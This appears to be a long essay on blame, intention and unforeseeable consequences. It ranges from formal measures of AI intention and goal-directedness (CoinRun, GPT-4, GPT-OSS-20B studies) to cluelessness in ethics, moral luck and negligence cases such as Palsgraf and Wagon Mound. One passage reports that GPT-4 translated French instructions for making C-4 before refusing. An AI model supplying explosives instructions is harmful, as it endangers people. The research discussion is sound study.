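Patients die 30% of the time if the robot operates and always die if it doesn't. A robot that operates isn't to blame for a death, because the only alternative was worse. A robot that withheld surgery would have a blameworthiness of 0.7 if operating had no extra cost to it. If the cost of operating were 4 higher than that of withholding, and N were 10, this would fall to 0.42. By the same reasoning, we don't blame a man much for letting someone die if he could have saved them only by giving up his own life.

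The measure doesn't require intention, so it can apply to the gardener. If a bonfire in that wind causes a crash one time in 200, and taking the leaves to the tip never does, his blameworthiness for the crash is at most 0.005, whether or not anyone crashes that day. This fits Cushman's participants' judgments of how wrong an act was better than their judgments of how severely to punish it.

If a doctor honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had rather than his own. This is also the best way to handle the ignorant trading program. It may not intend to move the price, but we can calculate its blame as if it had known what its orders did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people will disagree about what a reasonable agent would have believed.

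Some results are harder to accept. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died either way, so Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 for a death he fully intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable, and point out that in real life nobody is certain to succeed.

Groups raise a similar problem. If each fisherman in a fleet rightly expects the others to overfish, he would barely change the chance that the stock collapses by holding back, so he bears very little blame. But the fleet, treated as a single agent, could have saved the fish, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this blame among the fishermen.

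### Reading intentions from behaviour

The causal model inside a real program is hard to inspect, and the program may not have one. Ward and colleagues therefore gave a second definition that uses only behaviour. An observer changes the agent's surroundings so that an outcome is guaranteed, then watches whether the agent acts differently. If so, the agent intended the outcome. They proved that the two definitions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

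Ward and colleagues applied their test to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin. Lauro di Langosco and colleagues had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it learned to get there reliably. On those levels it appeared to be pursuing the coin. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the character, however, it carried on to the end of the level, so by Ward's test it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course for them, so it passed. The full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues did not do, but the result shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first program's behaviour.

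Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention. In another conversation, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It kept dropping hints when he suggested an apple for breakfast, but stopped when he mentioned a banana himself.

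In a third example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that it had not recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name made avoiding harm more important than being helpful. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information. The same could be true of the ambulance, since aspirin may be the next useful advice once help is coming. These were demonstrations using single conversations, so they are better evidence of how the test works than of what GPT-4 intended.

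The test is also easy to pass. If a neighbour lights a stove in a room with a thermostat, the boiler stays off, so by this test the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

Later work has used these ideas to judge particular systems. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposed numerical measures of agency and intention for investigating what an autonomous system was doing when it caused unintended harm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward's definition and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic", but applies it to the design of an algorithm. It counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm has a certain structure because that structure causes the outcome. This seems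 closer to Wright's account of function than to a claim about what the program is trying to do.

### The mouse and the cheese

We can ask how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed towards an outcome, instead of whether the agent intends it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a score for this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). A mouse in a maze is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by supposing it is trying to get cheese.

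A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a clever one, so they don't assume that the mouse always makes the best move. For every level of success possible in the maze, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This gives a range of imaginary mice, from hopeless to expert, whose behaviour has no pattern except what their success requires. They then find the imaginary mouse whose behaviour best predicts the real one's.

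At a fork where the cheese is always on the right, the imaginary mouse that succeeds 90% of the time turns right 90% of the time. If the real mouse does the same, we can predict its turns better than by tossing a coin. The real mouse then scores about 0.53 bits, on a scale where 0 means we predict no better than a coin toss and 1 means we predict perfectly. A mouse that turns right 75% of the time scores about 0.19, and one that turns at random scores 0.

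But a mouse that just likes turning right would get the same score. To distinguish the two, we have to move the cheese, as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin. Even then, the score compares only the goals we have thought of.

### Is the goal in the mouse or in the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Some of its examples are easy to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard say that in a maze with no cheese, a wandering mouse is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese, because every route is equally good. But MacDermott and colleagues showed that an agent scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but a score of 0 for all of them still seems right.

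Their better argument is that we can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the same movements will often fit the description with or without it. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, a certain brand of mozzarella, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to keep it from another mouse. The frog that snaps at pellets raised the same problem. An experimenter can distinguish between any two of these goals, for example by swapping the mozzarella for cheddar or feeding the mouse first, but she can never test every possible description.

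Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures the fit between the animal and the observer's model of it. This is right, but the score is not a matter of opinion, because two observers who agree on the maze and the goal will calculate the same number. If it is low, they should both stop saying that the mouse is after cheese. The number can't prove, however, that "cheese" was the best description to test. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions.

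They also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and one of them may be bluffing, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent would settle what it intends, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. This shows that the weights of these small networks were hard to read, but researchers can also look at what happens inside a larger network while it is working.

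Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They asked it to reach a goal square in grids with walls, moving one square at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions.

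With these maps, Arghal and colleagues could check whether a bad move made sense for an agent with a mistaken picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four directions and often two of them are equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the probes' maps were blurred. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer at the places where they had read the map, its moves didn't change, so it isn't clear that the model was using the map they found.

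The study helps with one weakness of judging by behaviour alone, which is that a lost agent and an agent with no goal can make the same wrong turn. It doesn't answer the argument about describing goals, because the researchers told the model where to go and measured everything against that goal. In some grids they included a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model always fetched it. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. Fetching the useless key is a mistake if the model's goal is to reach the goal square, but not if its goal is to collect keys along the way.

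## Consequences nobody can foresee: the bandit and Hitler's ancestor

An electrician could have warned the robot surgeon's owners about the worn fuse, but nobody could have warned the bandit in a story that the philosopher James Lenman told in 2000 and that Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman called Angie, whom he finds hiding in a house that is about to burn. On a whim, he lets her live. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's millions of victims are also, in Lenman's words, victims of Richard's mercy.

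Someone who says that Richard was really bringing about the Holocaust is right on the causal reading, in the sense that Hitler would not have existed if Angie had died that day. The functional reading is false, because nothing that happened in the twentieth century explains why Richard spared her. The intentional reading is also false, because he had no idea that Hitler would ever exist. Richard doesn't have to answer for the Holocaust, because it was about as unforeseeable as a consequence can be, but he does have to answer for the villagers.

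An observer who blames Richard for Hitler because he spared Hitler's ancestor must also explain why he ignores the descendants that the villagers Richard killed would have had. For all anyone knows, one of them would have been worse than Hitler, in which case the same reasoning would count in favour of the massacre.

The causal reading is also weaker than it looks. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) uses the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. Pressing a light switch is an insensitive cause of the light coming on, because it works whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. A sensitive cause has its effect only if many other things happen exactly as they did. Richard's mercy led to Hitler only because, for two thousand years, particular people met, married and conceived children at particular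 moments. A midwife who saved another of Hitler's ancestors in 1400 could equally be called the cause, and so could whoever introduced his grandparents. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to call any one such act "the" cause.

### How far an ordinary act reaches

Sparing a pregnant woman affects who will exist later, but so do much smaller acts. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach each stretch of pavement at a slightly different time, delaying or hurrying other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. Shiller puts the number of chromosome combinations that one couple can produce at about 70 trillion, so they are very unlikely to have the same child by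 chance. The different child will go on to delay other people and have different children.

We can estimate how fast such changes spread by following Angie's descendants. Hitler was born in 1889, nearly 2,000 years after the raid, or about 80 generations of 25 years. If Angie and her descendants each have two children who grow up to be parents, she has 2ⁿ descendants in the nth generation.

| Generation | Approximate date | Descendants, by doubling |
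|---|---|---|
| 10 | AD 150 | 1,024 |
| 20 | AD 400 | 1 million |
| 30 | AD 650 | 1.1 billion |
| 80 | AD 1900 | 1.2 million billion billion |

The last figure can't be right, since it gives Angie about 800 trillion descendants for every person alive when Hitler was born. Even the figure for AD 650 is several times the world's population at the time.

The mistake is to assume that no two of Angie's descendants ever have children together. If two of them marry and have two children, doubling counts two for the husband and two for the wife, although there are only two children. Such marriages are rare at first, but become normal as her descendants fill the region. Once nearly everyone there is descended from her, her descendants can increase only as fast as the population does, or by spreading elsewhere. The same happens if we count backwards. Hitler's family tree has 2⁸⁰ places for ancestors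 of Angie's generation, but the same people fill many of those places. (Shiller gives a figure of around 2¹⁰⁰, which fits generations of 20 years.)

The true number is still enormous. Some family lines die out early, but those that survive spread widely. Shiller concludes that most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century had Hitler among them, so she was not unusual in being his ancestor. She was very probably also an ancestor of many of the soldiers who defeated Hitler and many of the people he killed.

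### Lenman's argument against consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Lenman thought that the far-reaching effects of ordinary acts refute it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Most morally important acts, and many trivial ones, change who will exist, and so have huge effects that we can't predict. The effects we can foresee are tiny by comparison. If rightness depends on all the effects together, we can hardly ever know whether an act is right.

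Lenman applied this to Hitler himself. The Holocaust changed who met whom and who had children, so its effects will also last as long as there are people. A consequentialist therefore can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we know he did, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

One reply is that my act's consequences don't include what other people later choose to do. Davidson noticed that we talk this way when Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, since we don't say that Jones shot Clifford. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, this reply is awkward for a consequentialist. He thinks we should send food to a starving village whether drought or a corrupt government caused the famine, so it would be odd for him to ignore harms just because they come about through other people.

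Other moral theories have a version of the same problem because, as Greaves notes, any plausible theory gives consequences some weight. A rule against causing serious harm may be even harder to follow if it covers harms we can't foresee. Friederich cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that such a rule would leave us unable to do anything. A drive to the shops changes the timing of other people's journeys, so it will eventually help to cause deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

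Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore hoped that the effects of an act become trivial with time. J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves finds this implausible because the number of people whose identity depends on an act increases with each generation.

Shiller defends Moore's conclusion differently, by supposing that some events are genuinely a matter of chance. For example, one coin might land heads 98% of the time and another tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias only about 51% of the time. So the choice of first coin hardly affects the hundredth toss, even though each toss strongly affects the next.

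If history is like this, sparing Angie gave Hitler a minute chance of existing instead of none. But it hardly changed the chance of a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century, because Angie's descendants were no more likely than other people's to become dictators. This reasoning about chances seems right, but as Shiller admits, it leaves open whether anything really happens by chance. If the laws of nature settle everything in advance, one future follows if Angie lives and another if she dies, and the two may be very different.

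### The best act and the reasonable act

A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a painful but not dangerous skin complaint. The first will relieve it. One of the other two will cure it and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better. The philosopher Frank Jackson used this case to show that the reasonable act need not be the one most likely to be best.

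An act is objectively right if it turns out at least as well as any alternative would have. It is right relative to the evidence if it is the best choice given what the agent has reason to believe. Consequentialists usually determine what is right relative to the evidence by expected value, calculated in the same way as the robot surgeon's expected utility. The doctor can be sure both that her prescription is right relative to the evidence and that it is not objectively right.

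Lenman's argument is strong against anyone who expects us to find the objectively right act. Even with two thousand years of hindsight, we don't know whether Richard did the objectively right thing, because we know about Hitler but nothing about the people who would have lived if Angie had died. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek goes further and argues that the foundations of objective consequentialism are dubious. One rescue he considers is to understand consequences in terms of the probabilities our evidence supports.

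On the evidence available in the village, sparing Angie was plainly better than killing her. A consequentialist can say so if the unknown effects don't change that comparison.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Greaves shows that the unknown good and bad effects of an act are very unlikely to cancel out exactly, though people often say they do. Suppose that helping the old lady leads to 10,000 later changes, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by the value of one safe crossing. If the changes are independent, their total will on average be about 80 crossings away from zero, in either direction. With a million changes, the average distance is about 800. It grows with the square root of the number of changes, so the one crossing we know about is very unlikely to decide which act turns out better.

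The effects can still cancel in expectation. Greaves can imagine that helping the old lady leads, by some long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. She can just as easily imagine that walking past leads to him. If she gives each story a probability of one in a billion, the dictator lowers the expected value of both acts by the same amount. The old lady's safe crossing is then the only difference between them, so Greaves should help.

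Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. In Greaves's example, you know only that she is about to take a book from her shelf, and that each book has a cover of a single colour. The probability of red is one half if you list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you list them as red and nine other colours. You have no evidence that favours either list.

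Greaves accepts that the principle is false as a general rule, but not that we should give up all reasoning of this kind. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, you should surely give heads a probability of one half. The stories about the old lady are more like the coin than the books, because every story in which helping causes a disaster has an exact counterpart in which walking past causes it. It would be a mistake to think, for no reason, that helping was nine times as likely as walking past to produce the dictator. Doctors and insurers rely on reasoning similar to Greaves's.

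Lenman also thought that the known effects of an act could give a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act, because so much is at stake in the unknown ones. The philosopher Richard Chappell replies, in an essay with the same title as Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, that the strength of the reason depends on the value of the known effects, not on how much else is at stake. Saving a child's life is worth one life, however many other lives may depend on it in ways we can't see.

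Another complaint is that an expected value of zero can describe two very different situations. We may know that an act has no important remote effects, or we may know that it has enormous ones but have no idea whether they are good or bad. Lenman called it sophistry to treat these alike. Chappell agrees that they differ, but thinks the difference should affect our feelings rather than our actions. Suppose the gods give you a box and tell you that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You have no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but you should care very much which it would do and wish you could find out.

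If all these replies failed, we might be unable to tell which acts do good, but it would not follow that doing good doesn't matter. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world, and holds that it should trouble consequentialists no more than such scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. The comparison helps defend the claim that consequentialism is true, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what to do.

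### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. She thinks these cases are harmless but others are not. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bednets treated with insecticide. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly because the nets save young children's lives, a benefit they can estimate from good data. But the children who survive will grow up and have children. When fewer children die, parents may also decide to have fewer. The overall effect may be a larger population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

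This is complex cluelessness. We have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of giving the money would be much better than those of keeping it, some reason to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The matching stories no longer help, because an argument that the world has too many people is not the mirror image of an argument that it has too few. Both arguments are inconclusive, but that doesn't make their conclusions equally probable.

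Greaves tentatively explores the idea that a donor in this position should keep several sets of probabilities in mind rather than settle on one. Giving has the higher expected value on some sets, and keeping the money does on others. Two possible rules for choosing then give her little guidance. A permissive rule allows any act unless some alternative does better on every set, so she may do either. A strict rule allows an act only if no alternative does better on any set, which forbids both.

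Friederich responds by asking how the feared harm would come about. If it depends on a long series of accidents, as when a bednet saves a child who becomes a brutal military leader, the cause is sensitive and the donor can ignore it as a case of simple cluelessness. If the harm would happen fairly reliably, researchers can look for it. The charity evaluator GiveWell investigated whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, hurt local net sellers, lead to unequal treatment, or take skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. On population, Friederich points out that life expectancy has risen and extreme poverty has fallen since the 1960s, when some writers predicted catastrophe.

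This is good advice for a donor, but it answers only part of Greaves's worry. Researchers can count resistant mosquitoes, but nobody can yet observe how a larger population will affect the world in two hundred years.

In a 2020 lecture, Greaves suggested choosing acts for their long-term effects from the start, for example by trying to reduce the risk of human extinction. Friederich replies that such efforts are especially likely to backfire. Reducing stocks of nuclear weapons could make a first strike more tempting, because the enemy would have less to retaliate with. Research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight could weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions. Here, too, there are reasons on both sides, and there is often no past record to study.

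The line between simple and complex cases is not sharp either. Someone who helps the old lady is a little more likely to be friends with her in five years, or in love with her son, so the possibilities after helping and not helping don't match exactly. Friederich therefore calls cluelessness simple when we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better than those of another. Richard's case is still simple by this definition, because he had no reason to think that Angie's remote descendants would be worse than anyone else's. The only known consideration was her life.

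### The lorry driver and moral luck

Hitler's crimes don't count against Richard, because Richard couldn't control whether Angie's descendants would include a dictator. But nobody fully controls the more immediate results of an act either. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel asked in their 1976 papers how far our moral judgements should depend on luck.

Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He is guilty of only a little carelessness if nobody steps in front of him, but if a child runs out and the brakes fail, he has killed the child and will blame himself for it, though he was no more careless. In another case, a would-be murderer fails only because a bird flies into the path of his bullet. Luck also affects the tests people face. A German who left on business in 1930 and lived quietly in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed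 at home. Nagel's difficulty was that we think people should be judged only for what they control, but when we remove everything that depends on luck, almost nothing seems left to judge.

Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to go to Tahiti and paint. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. One can resist this by separating the best act from the reasonable one. Whether leaving was reasonable depended on his prospects when he left, and good paintings can't improve those afterwards. His wife and children have a complaint whether or not he succeeds.

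Williams's other famous case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, the regret a person has about something because he did it. A passenger in the cab may be just as sad that the child is dead, but will not feel he has to do something for the parents. People will try to comfort the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault. They are right, but Williams observed that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

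Some philosophers, including Norvin Richards, have replied that luck affects only what we know about a person's fault. After a fatal crash, the police test the brakes and find that the driver neglected them. An equally careless driver who gets home safely never has to explain himself. This accounts for much of the difference in how we treat them, but people judge an agent more harshly after a bad result even when they know exactly what the agent knew, as did Aiyer and colleagues' participants, who knew the surgeon's odds. A defender of the reply has to treat this remaining difference as outcome bias.

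Another reply is that luck changes what a person owes. The driver whose bad brakes killed a child owes her parents an explanation, an apology and perhaps money, while the one who got home safely owes nobody any of these. We can still hold that the two drivers were equally at fault. Michael Zimmerman makes the related point that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things than the lucky one, but not to a greater degree.

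This second reply also accounts for the case of the lorry driver, who is not at fault. The parents could reasonably hope to hear from him, and a decent man would want to visit them. It doesn't explain as well why the law punishes Cushman's two drunk drivers so differently, because prison doesn't repair anything for the victim's family.

If Richard somehow learned about Hitler, he might be horrified, but he would have much better reason to regret killing Angie's neighbours than sparing her. He would have little reason to feel about sparing her the way the lorry driver feels about killing the child. The lorry would have killed almost any child who ran out at that moment, whereas Richard's mercy led to Hitler only through eighty generations of other people's choices and accidents.

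## Negligence law and unforeseen harm: an explosion and a harbour fire

In England or the United States, the lorry driver usually doesn't have to pay the dead child's parents if he was driving carefully, but he does if he had neglected his brakes. Someone who harms another person by failing to take reasonable care commits a civil wrong called negligence and owes the victim money, even if he didn't intend the harm or think of it.

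Judges can't hold a careless driver liable for everything that would have gone differently if he had checked his brakes, so they have to limit liability somehow. For much of the twentieth century they argued about whether to limit it to the direct consequences of the carelessness or to those that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

### The plank in the hold

Stevedores were moving cases of benzine, a kind of petrol, between the holds of the ship *Thrasyvoulos*. They had laid boards over the opening of one hold as a platform. Through their carelessness, a rope or sling knocked a board into the hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour. The fire destroyed the ship.

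The owners claimed against the ship's charterers, who were responsible for the stevedores. Arbitrators put the damages at almost £200,000. They found that a falling board could be expected to do some damage, but that nobody could reasonably have anticipated a spark. In *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), the English Court of Appeal made the charterers pay for the whole ship.

Lord Justice Scrutton held that foresight matters only in deciding whether an act was negligent. Dropping the board was negligent because it might have hurt a workman or damaged the cargo. Since the act was negligent, the charterers had to pay for any damage directly traceable to it, unless the damage came from an independent cause. Their junior counsel had admitted that a careless person must pay even if the damage is larger than he expected, but argued that he needn't pay for a type of damage he couldn't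 have expected. Lord Justice Bankes saw no reason to treat an unexpected type of damage differently from an unexpected amount.

The court was deciding only who should bear the loss, and nobody claimed that the stevedores were really burning a ship. Its answer has some merit, since the stevedores had done something wrong and the owners had not. But £200,000 is a large liability for a moment's clumsiness with a rope, and "direct" is a vague word. If smoke from a gardener's bonfire drifts across a motorway and drivers brake and collide, it is hard to say whether the pile-up is a direct result of the bonfire.

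### The parcel on the platform

Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket to Rockaway Beach and was waiting on a Long Island Railroad platform. Two men ran for a different train, which was already moving. The second jumped aboard with a parcel and seemed about to fall. One guard pulled him in while another pushed him from behind, and the parcel fell on the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Mrs Palsgraf. (The encyclopedia entry *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* says a rush of frightened people may have knocked them over instead.) She sued the railroad and won $6,000.

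In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co* (1928), New York's highest court overturned Palsgraf's award of damages by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that negligence is always negligence towards somebody. The guards may have been careless with the passenger's parcel, but nothing about it suggested any danger to a woman standing many feet away, so they had not breached any duty to her. Even if a guard had thrown the parcel down on purpose, he would not have appeared to threaten her safety, and Cardozo thought the railroad could hardly be more liable because the act was an accident.

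He also imagined a guard who stumbles over what looks like a bundle of old newspapers but is really a can of dynamite. The guard has not wronged a passenger at the far end of the platform. If he stumbles over somebody's suitcase instead, he may have wronged its owner, but it would be strange if this gave the distant passenger a claim that she wouldn't have had if the object had been rubbish.

Cardozo was willing to assume, consistently with *Polemis*, that someone who is careless towards a particular person must pay that person for every consequence, however extraordinary. On his view, too, the ship's owners could have sued, because the stevedores had put the ship at risk. His rule limits who can claim but leaves open how much they can claim.

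Judge William Andrews, who wrote the dissent, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the whole world. In his view, a man who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch. The guards had been careless, so the only question left was which results the railroad was liable for. Andrews thought judges stop tracing consequences at a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. "This is not logic," he wrote. "It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule about fires. If a careless railroad sets your haystack alight and the sparks burn down your house and your neighbour's, you can recover your loss but your neighbour can't, although the railroad caused both fires in the same way.

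Andrews suggested considering several things, including how far away the harm was in time and space, how many other causes intervened, and whether a prudent person would have foreseen it. He thought these favoured Mrs Palsgraf because she was only 25 or 30 feet away, she was hurt at once, and anyone could predict that such an explosion would injure somebody on the platform.

Much of the disagreement comes from when each judge began. Cardozo asked what the guards could have foreseen before the parcel fell, while Andrews, with the phrase "given such an explosion", asked what someone could have foreseen once it had blown up. Almost any harm looks foreseeable if we start late enough in the sequence of events. Given thick smoke on a motorway, a crash is likely, but the gardener had to decide whether to light his fire before there was any smoke. Cardozo's starting point is therefore fairer to the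 person whose care we are judging. Andrews was more candid about the need to draw a line, because even Cardozo's rule requires somebody to decide how far away is too far. When Mrs Palsgraf's lawyers asked for another hearing, the New York Court of Appeals said that she would have lost even if she had been standing nearer.

### One fire, two lawsuits

Early on 30 October 1951, the ship *Wagon Mound* was taking on furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The ship's engineers carelessly let a large quantity overflow, and it drifted to a timber wharf about 600 feet away, where the Morts Dock company was repairing the ship *Corrimal*. The company's works manager saw the oil and stopped his men from welding. He asked the manager of the *Wagon Mound*'s wharf whether it was safe to go on, and the answer and his own beliefs about furnace oil persuaded him that it was. Two days later, molten metal fell from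 the timber wharf onto cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The cotton set fire to the oil, and the fire severely damaged the wharf.

Morts Dock sued the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. After hearing a distinguished scientist testify, the trial judge found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. But the oil had also stuck to Morts Dock's slipways and made them harder to use. That damage was so slight that Morts Dock didn't claim for it. Under *Polemis*, however, it was enough to make the charterers liable for the fire, and the Australian courts felt bound to follow *Polemis*.

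The charterers appealed to the Privy Council in London, which at the time heard appeals from Australia. In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), it ruled that they didn't have to pay and that *Polemis* was no longer good law. Under the new rule, a careless person has to pay only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

Viscount Simonds, giving the Privy Council's reasons, thought it unjust that someone whose small fault had caused trivial, foreseeable damage should have to pay for a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. He also imagined a case in which the fire burns two people's property but the oil dirties a slipway belonging to only one of them. Under *Polemis*, the slipway's owner could recover his losses from the fire, but his neighbour, who had lost just as much in the same fire, could not.

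An Australian judge had said that any man in the street would name the oil spill as the cause of the fire. Simonds replied that the man would probably add that he would never have thought it possible. "After the event even a fool is wise," he wrote, warning against hindsight bias. He also held that a careless defendant must pay for harm, however indirect, if he could have foreseen the events that came between his act and the harm.

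The owners of the *Corrimal* and the *Audrey D* then sued over the same fire. A different trial judge found that the ship's officers would have regarded the oil as very difficult, but not impossible, to light on water. If they had thought about it, they would have seen fire as a possibility in very exceptional circumstances. He still concluded that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), the Privy Council disagreed and held the charterers liable for £80,000 to the owners of the *Corrimal* and £1,000 to the owners of the *Audrey D*.

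The evidence had changed because the new claimants, the shipowners, could argue that the oil was dangerous without putting their own claim at risk. Morts Dock had good reason not to argue this, because its own manager had restarted the welding. If the company had proved that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineers ought to have expected a fire, the charterers would have answered that its manager ought to have expected one too. In New South Wales at that time, a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to the damage recovered nothing.

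In the 1966 decision, Lord Reid also clarified the law by distinguishing a far-fetched possibility, which a reasonable person would ignore, from a real but small risk. His example of a small risk was *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case in which a cricketer hit a ball out of the ground and injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, so the accident was plainly foreseeable. The club was still not negligent, because the chance of hitting anybody was minute and a reasonable person would have been justified in doing nothing about it. The engineers had no reason to neglect even a small risk, because letting oil run into the harbour was illegal and wasted valuable oil, and they could easily have stopped it.

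The two decisions are consistent as law, but the court found in 1961 that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineers could not have foreseen the fire, and in 1966 that they could. When a court finds that a harm was unforeseeable, it is deciding between two parties on the evidence they chose to bring. The works manager had seen the danger and stopped the welding two days before the fire, so the first case does not show that nobody could have seen it.

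### What a precaution is worth

Lord Reid weighed the risk of fire against the trouble of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand had already written this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor after men from a tug failed to secure it. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. If he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps. Hand decided that the barge's owner had also been careless and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

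Let P be the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause, and B the burden of preventing it. Someone who takes no precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a warehouse owner stores drums of cleaning fluid next to a carpet shop, and trays to catch leaks would cost her $1,000. If there is a 1% chance that a leak will ruin carpets worth $50,000, the expected loss is $500. That is less than the cost of the trays, so she isn't negligent if she does without them. If there is instead a 1% chance that leaking fluid will start a fire and do $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $100,000, and she ought to buy the trays.

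But she ought to buy them only if she could reasonably have known that a fire was possible. If every chemist believes that the fluid can't burn, the true chance of a fire may still be 1%, but she has no way to include it in her calculation. P has to be the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand.

The formula determines whether she was careless, but not which losses she has to pay for. Suppose the trays cost only $400. Then the risk to the carpets alone makes it careless not to buy the trays. If the fluid leaks and, to the chemists' astonishment, catches fire, her carelessness has caused $10 million of damage. Under *Polemis* she owes all of it, but under the rule that replaced *Polemis* she owes nothing for the fire, because fire was not the kind of harm whose risk made her careless.

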